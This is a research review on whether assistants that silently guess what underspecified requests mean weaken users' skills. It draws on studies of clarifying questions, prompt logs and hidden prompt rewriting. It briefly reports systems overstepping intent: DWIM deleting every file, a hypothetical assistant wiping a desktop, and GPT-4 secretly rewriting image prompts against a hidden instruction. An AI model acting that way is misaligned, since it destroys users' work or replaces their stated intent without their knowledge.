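# Does AI That Guesses What Users Mean Weaken Their Skills and Self-Correction?

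## What silent repair is and which skills it might affect

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language and return text, code or completed actions. Many of those requests are incomplete. A tenant whose radiators have gone cold types "email landlord heating" and receives a finished, polite letter that reports that the heating has stopped working, asks for a repair as soon as possible and thanks the landlord in advance. The assistant worked out what to write from those three words and from what people who write to landlords about heating usually want.

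The tenant's message is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out information the assistant needs for a good result. Intent inference is the assistant's guess at what the user wants beyond the words. Any effect on the user's skills depends on how the assistant handles the gap, which it can do in three main ways.

In silent repair, the assistant fills the gap without mentioning it, so the tenant gets only the letter. The term also covers correcting mistakes. If the tenant had written that the heating failed on "Tuesday 4 November" and that date was a Wednesday, an assistant that corrected the day without saying so would be making a silent repair. In visible repair, the assistant writes the same letter but adds a line above it to say it assumed that the heating was broken and that the tenant wanted a repair, not a rent reduction. With a clarifying question, the assistant asks whether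 the heating has failed or the bill is too high, and since when, before writing the letter.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, used a similar division for deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. They removed details from research questions and sorted the agents' responses into Unaware, Assume and Ask. On the questions with the most detail removed, Unaware made up 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Unaware is close to silent repair but not identical, because the sorting used the agent's reasoning record as well as its final answer. An assumption that appeared only in the reasoning could count as Assume even if a user would never have noticed it.

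*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) distinguishes two ways a request can be incomplete. The goal can be unclear ("help me work on this text", which could mean translate or summarize), or the goal can be clear but missing details ("recommend a laptop", with no budget). The tenant's three words have both problems. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses "underspecified" only for missing details, because an unclear goal tends to show in the wording and a missing detail does not. A model can fill in a missing detail without asking, and users rarely know what information it lacked.

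### Three abilities

Task skill is the ability to do the work itself, which in this case means writing a letter that gets the heating fixed. Request-writing skill is the ability to work out what you want and state it so that someone else can act on it. Self-correction is the ability to notice your own error and fix it without being given the answer.

The tenant could lose any one of these skills and keep the others. Suppose the tenant is a paralegal who drafts letters by hand all day but types only three words whenever an assistant is available. This tenant will still be able to write letters, but may be losing the habit of deciding what to ask for before asking. A different tenant might give the assistant exact instructions, including the date of the failure, the two phone calls the landlord ignored and the wish for a repair by Friday, but be unable to write a decent letter alone. A third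 might do both well but no longer check the assistant's drafts, and so send a letter that offers the plumber access on a day when nobody is home.

The letter to the landlord in this example is itself a request, and the landlord will probably put less effort into guessing what the user means than the assistant did. Task skill and request-writing skill therefore overlap here, unlike when somebody asks for help with an equation.

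Writing requests is hard even for people who know their subject. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that it will stay hard as machines take over more of the execution, because people cannot list in advance everything that might matter to them and tend to leave out what seems obvious. In preparatory work, Wen and colleagues had three junior researchers put their own questions to a research agent for two weeks, check each answer, and reword the question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked, most often a limit of scope, such as a period or a place (45% of the 176), or a precise technical term (37%). There were only three researchers, and they had been told to keep revising, but they wrote the better questions in response to unsatisfactory answers.

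### Why a good letter is weak evidence of learning

The tenant's letter may be excellent, but the assistant wrote it. Psychologists have long dealt with this problem by distinguishing performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, when behaviour and knowledge fluctuate from moment to moment. It defines learning as the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember later and cope with new situations.

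Learning and performance can change independently. Someone who rides the bus to work every day learns the route, but this doesn't show until they have to drive. In a 1930 experiment that the review describes, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and before then it made as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the food appeared, the group's errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along. They had been learning the maze without showing it. Performance can also rise with little learning, and some conditions that make practice harder and more error-prone lead to better memory or skill later. Psychologists call these conditions desirable difficulties.

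A tenant who receives twenty well-made letters from an AI may stop practising, or may learn from them how to write one. The letters alone are not enough to tell which has happened. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, made the same distinction for earlier software, between effects *with* a computer, which occur during use, and effects *of* it, which remain afterwards.

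An unassisted test measures what a person can still do without the tool. It is more informative after a delay and on new material. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes such a test for judging evidence, in which people assess new claims on topics they have not practised, months later and without the assistant. One example is a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial used trained athletes. A person who has learned to ask whether the people in the study resemble the people in the claim can apply that rule to any topic.

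The tenant would need a separate test for each ability. After six months, they could write a letter about a leaking roof by hand (task skill), brief a stranger who will do exactly what the brief says (request-writing skill), and look for mistakes in one of their own old drafts without being told where the mistakes are (self-correction).

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had people play a game, scored in discs, with an AI assistant and then without one. Across 97 players, the two scores had a correlation of −0.31, so those who did better with help tended to do somewhat worse alone. This does not prove that the help caused the lower scores, since weaker players may simply have followed the assistant more closely. But it does mean that the assisted score can't be used as a measure of a player's own ability.

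Studies usually report differences between groups as effect sizes, written *d* or *g*. An effect size is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose people who practised letters with an assistant later average 61 points out of 100 on an unassisted letter, people who practised alone average 65, and the standard deviation is 10. Then

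*d* = (61 − 65) / 10 = −0.4.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group outscores about two-thirds of the other group. With a standard deviation of 20, the same four points would give only −0.2. *g* is interpreted the same way but includes a small correction for small samples. In the disc game, players who had the assistant and thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns later held 1.78 more discs per unassisted game than the comparison group, a *d* of 0.59, which implies a standard deviation of about three discs.

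### Skills that never form and skills that fade

A person who scores low on an unassisted test may never have acquired the skill, or may have lost it through lack of use. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls failing to develop a skill never-skilling and losing one deskilling. Greengrass also describes mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the tool's errors into later reasoning. *AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with trainees and deskilling with experienced clinicians. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* makes a similar distinction between the erosion of expertise and the loss of chances to acquire it.

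Researchers have reasonable estimates of how fast some skills fade without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills with a physical component and found that people who stopped using them lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. These numbers do not transfer directly to letter-writing, which is a different sort of skill, and they do not apply to a tenant who has never written a formal letter and so has no skill to lose yet.

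### Fan's framework

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) gives a framework that distinguishes these things. It applies to any kind of AI help, and the tenant's case fits into it as follows.

| Quantity | Symbol | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Form of help the system assigns | Z | A finished letter with no note of the assumptions |
| Share of the mental work the person actually does | A | Naming the topic, and perhaps reading the letter before sending it |
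| Immediate output | Y | The letter |
| Unaided ability before and after a period of use | K₀ and K₁ | The letters the tenant could write alone in January and in June |
| Change in unaided ability | ΔK = K₁ − K₀ | The difference between January and June |

Fan also distinguishes between using a largely formed capability and still forming one. The same person can be in either state, depending on the capability. For example, a senior programmer is a learner when working with an unfamiliar code library.

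Fan's most useful distinction for studying silent repair is between the form of help (Z) and how the mental work is shared (A). That share can differ across planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction. Two tenants can receive the same silently repaired letter, and one sends it unread while the other notices that it never mentions the baby in the flat and adds a sentence. Only the second tenant did the monitoring and correcting. A system can encourage this behaviour but can't guarantee it. In the evidence Fan reviews, three studies randomly assigned the form of help, and none randomly assigned the share of mental work. Fan therefore treats the idea that later ability depends on who does the thinking as a strong but unproven hypothesis.

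The framework also shows why skill formation is harder to study than decay. If a practised writer scores 70 in January and 60 in June, the loss appears as a ΔK of −10. If a beginner using the assistant goes from 30 to 32, ΔK is positive. But if similar beginners without the assistant went from 30 to 40, this beginner gained eight points less than they did, and researchers would need a comparison group to detect the difference.

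Fan's central point is that the large datasets do not measure people's unaided ability. The best-known, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations with an assistant and covers tasks, patterns of use and outputs. It contains neither K₀ nor K₁, so it cannot show whether anyone became more or less able to work alone. Controlled experiments do measure unaided ability, but on tens of people up to about a thousand, mostly students and novices. Fan concludes only that existing measurement cannot determine whether AI erodes skill formation across the population, and does not claim to show that it does.

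Fan names two exceptions where testing or rating is part of the platform, one for adaptive learning and one for competitive programming. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform of this kind over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. General-purpose assistants, like the one the tenant uses, have no built-in testing or rating. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that most research misses effects over time, and described a set of measures under study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. These include standardized tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access to ChatGPT, which could supply part of what Fan finds missing. They also include automatic grades of the students' conversations with ChatGPT, which record assisted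 work. OpenAI's list of outcomes includes persistence, motivation and recall, but not the ability to state a request.

### The suspected chain of causes

In the case against silent repair, a tenant types "email landlord heating" and the assistant fills in what is missing. Since three words were enough, the tenant puts no more into the next request, and perhaps less. The tenant no longer practices working out what to ask for or how to put it. The tenant also loses error signals, the poor letters and puzzled replies that would have shown that something was missing. After enough of this, the tenant can do less alone.

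The direct evidence so far is strongest for the last step, how people perform without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), for instance, found that people who lost access to AI after a short session did worse than people who never had it. The study compared having AI with not having it, so it doesn't show how much of the harm, if any, comes from silent repair.

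Silent repair may also leave the tenant's skills intact. The tenant may keep writing full requests out of habit, or get plenty of practice from messages to colleagues who are worse at guessing. The lost practice may also have taught little. The alternatives to silent repair would preserve different parts of that practice. A visible repair shows the tenant the error, provided the tenant reads it, but the assistant still does the specifying. A clarifying question makes the tenant supply the missing facts, but the assistant has already noticed that they were missing.

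## How assistants fill in what a request leaves out

Programs were correcting their users' mistakes decades before ChatGPT. In the 1970s, the programming system Interlisp included Warren Teitelman's DWIM ("do what I mean"). When certain errors stopped a program, DWIM looked for a likely correction and carried on. The manual's chapter on it, *Automatic Error Correction*, gives the example of a user who types PRETTYPRNT. No function has that name, so DWIM searches a list of functions the user often calls, finds PRETTYPRINT, prints the corrected name and runs the function.

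DWIM scored each word on its list by how closely it matched what the user had typed. CONZ is equally close to CONS and COND, so DWIM did not correct it. In "trusting" mode, DWIM made most corrections immediately. In "cautious" mode, it asked before changing the user's programs, but usually went ahead if the user didn't answer within a set time. In both modes, it printed what it had changed.

The manual reported that DWIM had almost never made a wrong correction for its roughly fifty users. It also argued that a wrong correction did no harm, because the program had already stopped and the user could undo the change. The only exception was a correction that set off something destructive, which the manual said had not happened yet. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, DWIM suited Teitelman's own typing errors better than other people's, and some users said the letters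 stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". In the glossary's best-known story about DWIM, a programmer tried to delete some backup files that did not exist, and DWIM interpreted the command as an instruction to delete all the files.

An AI assistant faces the same choices as DWIM, but it doesn't wait for an error before guessing. A tenant who types "Email landlord heating" causes no error, and an email based on the wrong guess looks as finished as one based on the right guess. The tenant has to read it to find out whether the assistant guessed correctly.

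### Candidate readings and a best guess

The tenant's three words have several plausible readings. The heating may have failed, the bill may be too high, or the tenant may want permission to fit a new thermostat. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and their training makes text that fits the most common reading the most likely. They do not normally list the possible readings with their probabilities, but describing the process as a choice among readings is still useful for working out when a guess is good enough.

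The assistant can also use evidence from outside the request. If the tenant mentioned a broken boiler last week and the assistant remembers past conversations, a repair becomes by far the most likely reading. OpenAI's current rules for its models include several pages on using such context. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes them as saying that the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of the request, and should work the information in "silently or naturally" where it can. The tenant may then get a letter about the boiler without noticing that the request never mentioned it. Some systems go further and rewrite the request itself without showing the user, as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 did.

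Once the assistant has a best guess, it can act on it or ask.

### When a question is worth asking

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, which M R and colleagues published in October 2026, treats this choice as a value-of-information problem. The value of a question is how much better the result will be, on average, if the assistant asks it before acting:

V(a | h) = Eₒ[ max E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max E[U(y) | h]

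Each "max" means that the assistant picks the output *y* with the highest expected value.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| h | The conversation so far | "Email landlord heating" |
| a | A question the assistant could ask | "Has the heating failed, or is the bill too high?" |
| o | The user's answer | "It's failed" |
| y | The output | The letter |
| U(y) | How much the output is worth to this user | How well the letter serves the tenant |
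| E | An average, weighted by probability | |

The first half of the formula is the value of the best letter the assistant could write after hearing the user's answer. The assistant doesn't yet know that answer, so it averages over the possible ones (Eₒ). The second half is the value of the best letter it can write now. The first half minus the second cannot be negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. Asking takes the user's time, so a question is worth asking only if the difference outweighs the value of that time.

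The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the probability that the tenant wants a repair is 0.7, a letter that matches what the tenant wants is worth 1, and a letter that doesn't is worth 0.2. Guessing is then worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

If the assistant asks and the tenant answers truthfully, the letter will be worth 1, so asking adds 0.24. Asking is worthwhile if the tenant's effort in reading and answering the question is equivalent to a loss of 0.1.

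| Probability of the likeliest reading | Value of guessing | Added by a question | After a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.24 | +0.14 |
| 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

When the assistant's guess has a 0.95 probability of being right, the burden of a question outweighs its benefit, so the assistant should fill the gap without asking. Below 0.875, it should ask, but that threshold depends on how bad a wrong guess is. If the wrong letter threatened to withhold the rent and was worth −2, the benefit of a question would be 0.15 even at a probability of 0.95, which is enough to justify asking.

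Better inference therefore leads to fewer questions. An assistant that improves from 0.7 to 0.95 on requests like the tenant's should, by this measure, stop asking about them. Users may offset some of this decline by handing over larger jobs, where mistakes do more harm.

The sum also leaves out what the user learns. U(y) is the value of this letter only, so a poor letter counts as a poor letter even if it would have taught the tenant to mention dates next time. If learning were added, a question in the 0.95 case would be worth asking if answering it taught the tenant something worth more than 0.06. But nobody has a good estimate of the value of that learning, and it may often be zero, since a tenant who answers "it's failed" has learned very little about writing requests.

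### Training a model to ask

The formula requires the assistant to predict which missing detail matters most. M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for image generation. They used another model to split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details. They then hid between one and fifteen details from each description and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary short request. The assistant saw only this request, while the full description served as a record of what the "user" wanted.

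A third model played the user. It had the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. After the questions, the assistant wrote its own description of the image, and the reward was the share of hidden details that a judge model found in it. In training, the assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and the method reinforced the attempts that recovered more details than average. Most attempts included the details that anyone could guess from the request, so an attempt gained an advantage mainly by asking questions that uncovered the others.

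On new descriptions, the untrained model recovered 28% of the hidden details and the trained model 78% when each had as many questions as there were details and a simulated user answered them all. Without questions, they recovered about 15% and 14%. Training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they usually asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

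The researchers then tested the model on 76 people in 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to fifteen. The assistant then wrote the final description, which the participant never saw, and the system generated one image from it. Each person did three sessions with the trained model and three with the untrained one. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question and answer was longer. The questions also brought the images slightly closer to the photographs with both models. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the gain was 0.016 with the trained model, nearly double the 0.0085 with the untrained one.

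The participants could look at the photograph throughout, and their first prompts were fairly full, with a median of 74 words. They still left out details that a good question could recover. The tenant, who has no such reference for the letter they want, may leave out more.

Both models asked questions, so the study compares good questions with worse ones, not asking with silent repair. It measured how close the images were and how much effort the exchange took, but not whether people wrote fuller first prompts afterwards, which would have been a measure of request-writing skill. M R and colleagues suggest that questions could help users recognize what they need to state, although the assistant would still find the gaps for them.

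### How seldom assistants ask

Records of real conversations show that assistants have mostly acted on their guesses rather than asking. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat. They used a language model to label each turn, after checking its labels against their own on a small sample. The assistants asked for or gave clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6%. Users also asked roughly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the assistants. In 45% of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which is another way to deal with an unclear request. For example, an assistant that isn't sure whether a tenant wants a repair or a refund can write both letters.

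The same study has a third set of conversations, in which a person played the assistant and helped others with tasks such as bookings. These human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the low rate for AI is not enough to show that it asks too little. How often users had to correct the assistant is a better sign. About 18% of users' turns with the AI systems were repairs, such as "I meant JavaScript, not Python", compared with 3% with the human assistants. The tasks were different, so part of the gap may come from what people were asking for. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, a user's turn had a 12% chance of dealing with a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance if the turn before had also dealt with one.

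Correcting an assistant's wrong guess is good for a user's skills, because typing "I meant JavaScript" is practice in stating what the request left out. The conversations come from older models, and an assistant that guessed JavaScript correctly would have saved the user the trouble of correcting it but also removed the chance to practice.

Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, some of which need a clarifying or follow-up question. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question on only about 2% of the rest. Some of those requests may not have needed a question, because the researchers chose them with a model that predicted users' reactions only moderately better than chance. Still, bad labels alone can't easily explain a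 gap that large.

All of those models are now out of date. Newer measurements are narrower but show a similar pattern. In the 2026 tests by Wen and colleagues described earlier, research agents often failed to detect what the vaguest questions left out. M R and colleagues found that their untrained model rarely asked questions when it could choose whether to ask.

### Why training may favour answering

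Developers usually train an assistant partly on preferences. A person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Suppose one reply to the tenant is a finished letter and the other is "Has the heating failed, or is the bill too high?" The letter is useful immediately if the guess is right, and it will often look good even if the guess is wrong. The question helps one turn later, after the rater has chosen.

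Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found signs of this in the training data. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of machine-generated preferences, the assistant asked a question in 13.8% of the preferred examples and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers then trained a small open model, first on example conversations and then on preferences, and tested it during training on conversations in which one crowd worker gave another emotional support. The first stage made no clear difference. The longer the model trained on preferences, the less closely the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched that of the human supporters. In a separate group of models trained on real people's preferences, the average rate of questions and acknowledgements fell by 7% or 12%, depending on the method.

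Instructions alone did not fix the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, the share of its turns with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, and many came at the wrong points in the conversation. Users will probably prefer an assistant that guesses to one that asks so many misplaced questions.

These were 2023 models, and developers have changed their methods since then. M R and colleagues also showed that a tendency to answer is not built into language models. When they gave the reward at the end of the conversation instead of after each reply, the model learned to ask. But they rewarded the final description, not whether the user could do without the model.

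### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant is supposed to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the value-of-information formula, under which a question is worth asking when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

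OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) by Releasebot, a site that collects product announcements. OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October, writing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions.

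The new Spec also sets limits on this. In passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, it criticizes both a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. By Mowshowitz's account, the Spec also tells the model to ask for clarification when needed and to cover several readings of an ambiguous question where possible.

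One of the Spec's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening "people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Of the rules described so far, this comes closest to covering the learning that the formula leaves out. It can support giving the tenant a finished letter, which lets them act when they might otherwise have put up with a cold flat. It can also support offering a question or a hint instead, which might leave them better able to write the next letter.

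Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* serves a similar purpose for Claude and is used directly in its training, although the company warns that the model may not always live up to it. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It also accepted reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply the code. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities.

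That rule is sensible for people who say they want to improve. Most people who ask for a letter just want the letter. The tenant who types three words has not said whether they also want to get better at writing letters, so the assistant has to guess that too.

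## Whether people specify less when assistants understand more

If three words get the tenant a good letter, the tenant has little reason to type more next time. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues more broadly that programming environments required users to formalize what they wanted and spreadsheets made them put their assumptions into formulas, while a chatbot lets people "just ask". It also argues that repeated reliance on chatbots wears skills down, but it doesn't test whether people specify less as a result.

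Records of real conversations can show whether people's requests have become less detailed. Several groups have studied such records, and their results point in different directions, partly because they measured different things.

### Shared prompts from 2023 and 2025

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share through a public link. Language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The main measure was whether a request for a task names the action. For example, "Summarize this article" names the action, while "Below is my essay" leaves ChatGPT to work out that the user wants edits or comments.

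| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task requests that name the action | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, first prompts only | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Sentence fragments, as a share of all requests | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material with no instruction, as a share of all requests | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| Requests with "please", "thanks" and the like | 16.2% | 10.9% |

Part of the first drop comes from later turns in a conversation, such as "continue" and "try again", which depend on what came before and made up more of the 2025 sample. Among first prompts, which are a cleaner comparison, the share fell by 12 percentage points. With only 296 first prompts for tasks in one year and 251 in the other, the margin of error is about eight points either way. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

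Users also shortened their sentences. Someone who would once have typed "translate this to English" can now type "to English" or just paste in the text. Indirect requests between people are often polite, but users' politeness fell over the same period. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer and are leaving more of the interpretation to it.

The study shows that people name the task less often, which is different from giving fewer details about it. "Email landlord heating" would probably count as naming the action, though it gives little detail. A tenant who pasted in a full history of the fault, with dates and phone calls, and added only "here's what happened" would count as leaving the action out.

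The two samples also come from different people. ChatGPT's audience became much larger between 2023 and 2025, and Šekrst and Karlić say they cannot tell whether any individual changed. People may also share conversations that went well or were funny, and these may not resemble the rest. The researchers found the opposite trend in a preliminary look at prompts from Reddit's r/ChatGPT community, where people trade advice on prompting.

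An earlier set of conversations also points the other way. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared WildChat prompts from different points between April 2023 and May 2024 and found that later ones tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. This finding was incidental to the study and rests on a reading of 30 pairs of prompts.

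### The same users over time

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through all of their conversations between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most records would begin near the person's first conversation. They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

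Individual users' messages barely changed in complexity, which the researchers measured by average sentence length. It rose by 6–10%. Changes across the whole population over the same months were about three times as large, mostly because people who joined later wrote differently from the start. Frequent users also wrote more complex messages than occasional users, but they had done so from early on, so most of that difference did not come from practice.

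The drop in the ChatGPT sample could have arisen in the same way. Suppose that early adopters name the action in 68% of their first prompts and always will, while newcomers do so in 50%. If newcomers write 70% of the first prompts in 2025, the overall share is

0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 50% = 55.4%,

which is what Šekrst and Karlić found. The 50% and the 70% are invented, but they show that the whole decline is possible without a single person changing their habits.

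The Copilot data has its own weaknesses as evidence about specification. A longer sentence may contain more detail or just more words. An average can also hide differences between users, some of whom may have become terser and others more thorough. The study tracks people as they gain experience over six months, not as their assistant gets much better at guessing.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that people form habits within their first few conversations. The study analysed about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, distinguished by anonymized internet addresses. It separated each opening message into the request itself and the phrasing around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". Regular users kept bringing new kinds of request at a steady rate, but their phrasing settled quickly. After about five conversations, the average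 user had only two to four ways of phrasing requests.

Users also tended to return to their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The link remained when the researchers allowed for stable differences between users, such as how polite they are in general. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the early conversations caused the later habits.

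Users can settle into a fixed way of phrasing requests and still specify more of what they want. Over seven conversations, one user's requests in the study became more abrupt but more specific, as the user dropped "please" and "I need" and started adding limits such as "simple words only in 60 words". If researchers measured requests by counting polite words or complete sentences, they would record this change as a decline.

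When 246 of the users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, to about the level of a new user's. They had chosen to switch, so they may have been unusually curious, and the study doesn't show whether their requests became more or less detailed. WildChat users are also unusual in general. Hicke and Tomlinson found that these users' tasks and topics most resemble those of Copilot's most frequent users.

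Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop experimenting because chatbots give a passable answer to almost anything. A user who gets a mediocre summary from a vague prompt may decide that the AI can't do better, when a different prompt would have produced a better summary. This is the step in the suspected chain where users lose error signals. But the researchers say they can't tell from their records whether people chose a few efficient phrasings or never discovered better ones.

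### When the assistant fails

Older voice assistants gave users plenty of error signals. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Apple, found that an unhelpful answer briefly discouraged smartphone users from using the assistant again. In data from August 2021, about a day after an unhelpful answer, people were roughly 3 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again than comparable people who had received a helpful one. The difference faded within about a week.

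The researchers then followed 5,000 users over six months and scored the wording of their requests for perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is under a language model trained on the same kind of request. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, and "Show me hourly weather forecast" scores 17.1. New users' average score was 30% higher than existing users' in their first month, but the two groups' scores converged over the following months. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful answer to a high-perplexity request, so the new users had good reason to change.

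Xiu and colleagues describe two processes behind this. Some people learned what the assistant could handle and reworded or narrowed their requests to suit it, while others gave up. Users who soon dropped out had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The study does not separate the two processes, and the second alone would lower the average because the people who left tended to use more unusual wording.

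People also sometimes stop asking newer systems for clarification. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), participants had to identify objects from an AI system's descriptions. Some asked it clarifying questions at first, then seemed to realize that it communicated poorly and stopped.

Even the voice-assistant users who adapted may have learned little about specifying what they want. The wording that worked was plainer and more predictable, and it covered only what the assistant could already do. A tenant might learn to say "email my landlord" and dictate the message, but would not learn that the message should include when the heating failed, because the assistant would send it either way. People learn to write better requests from failures only if the failures are related to what the requests left out.

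### When the assistant improves

Unlike these studies, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the assistant and observed how people responded. In December 2023, 1,893 participants each had 25 minutes to recreate a target image by writing prompts for an image generator. They had to make at least ten attempts and could see the target and their earlier results throughout. Each received $4, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus. The generator did not remember earlier prompts, so each one had to be complete.

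The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three arms:

- DALL-E 2, an older and weaker generator.
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to use the prompt as written.
- DALL-E 3 with its normal settings, under which the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the generator received it, usually by adding detail.

Participants didn't know that the system might rewrite their prompts. The researchers measured how closely the images matched the target, again on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

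People with DALL-E 3 and the hidden instruction scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. The extra words seem to have added detail rather than padding, since nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words in both groups.

To find out how much the longer prompts had contributed, the researchers reran every prompt from both groups on both generators. This gave four combinations of prompts and generator, shown here relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

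| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

In the top row, the prompts stay the same and only the generator changes, so the gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total, comes from the better generator. The remaining gain of about 0.008, shown in the right-hand column with the generator unchanged, comes from people adapting what they wrote. The researchers found no clear sign that this second gain depended on how skilled people were at the task.

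The bottom left figure, 0.0020, is too small to distinguish from zero, so DALL-E 3 users' prompts did about as well on the weaker generator as the prompts people had written for it. If the better tool had made its users careless about including details it could fill in, their prompts should have done worse.

With silent rewriting, people in the third arm scored only 0.0069 higher than people with DALL-E 2, so they lost 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%) of the improvement that DALL-E 3 had brought the other group. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

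The rewriting was meant to improve images in general, and these users wanted an exact copy, so a system that knew their goal might have done less damage. But 58% may understate the damage in this task, because GPT-4 did not always obey the hidden instruction and still altered 59% of the prompts in the second arm, though more lightly. Rewriting can also go wrong with text. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) tested a language model that rewrote users' prompts to chatbots, and most of the rewrites that lost the user's intent were for writing tasks, like the tenant's letter.

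The DALL-E experiment measured how closely the images matched a target. It didn't test whether people could write a better prompt the next day or brief a human illustrator. The models date from 2023, and newer models work with less help. Participants also saw the target next to every result, so, unlike the tenant, they could see what their prompt had failed to convey.

### Why effort might rise and then fall

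Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of how much effort a user should put into a prompt. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

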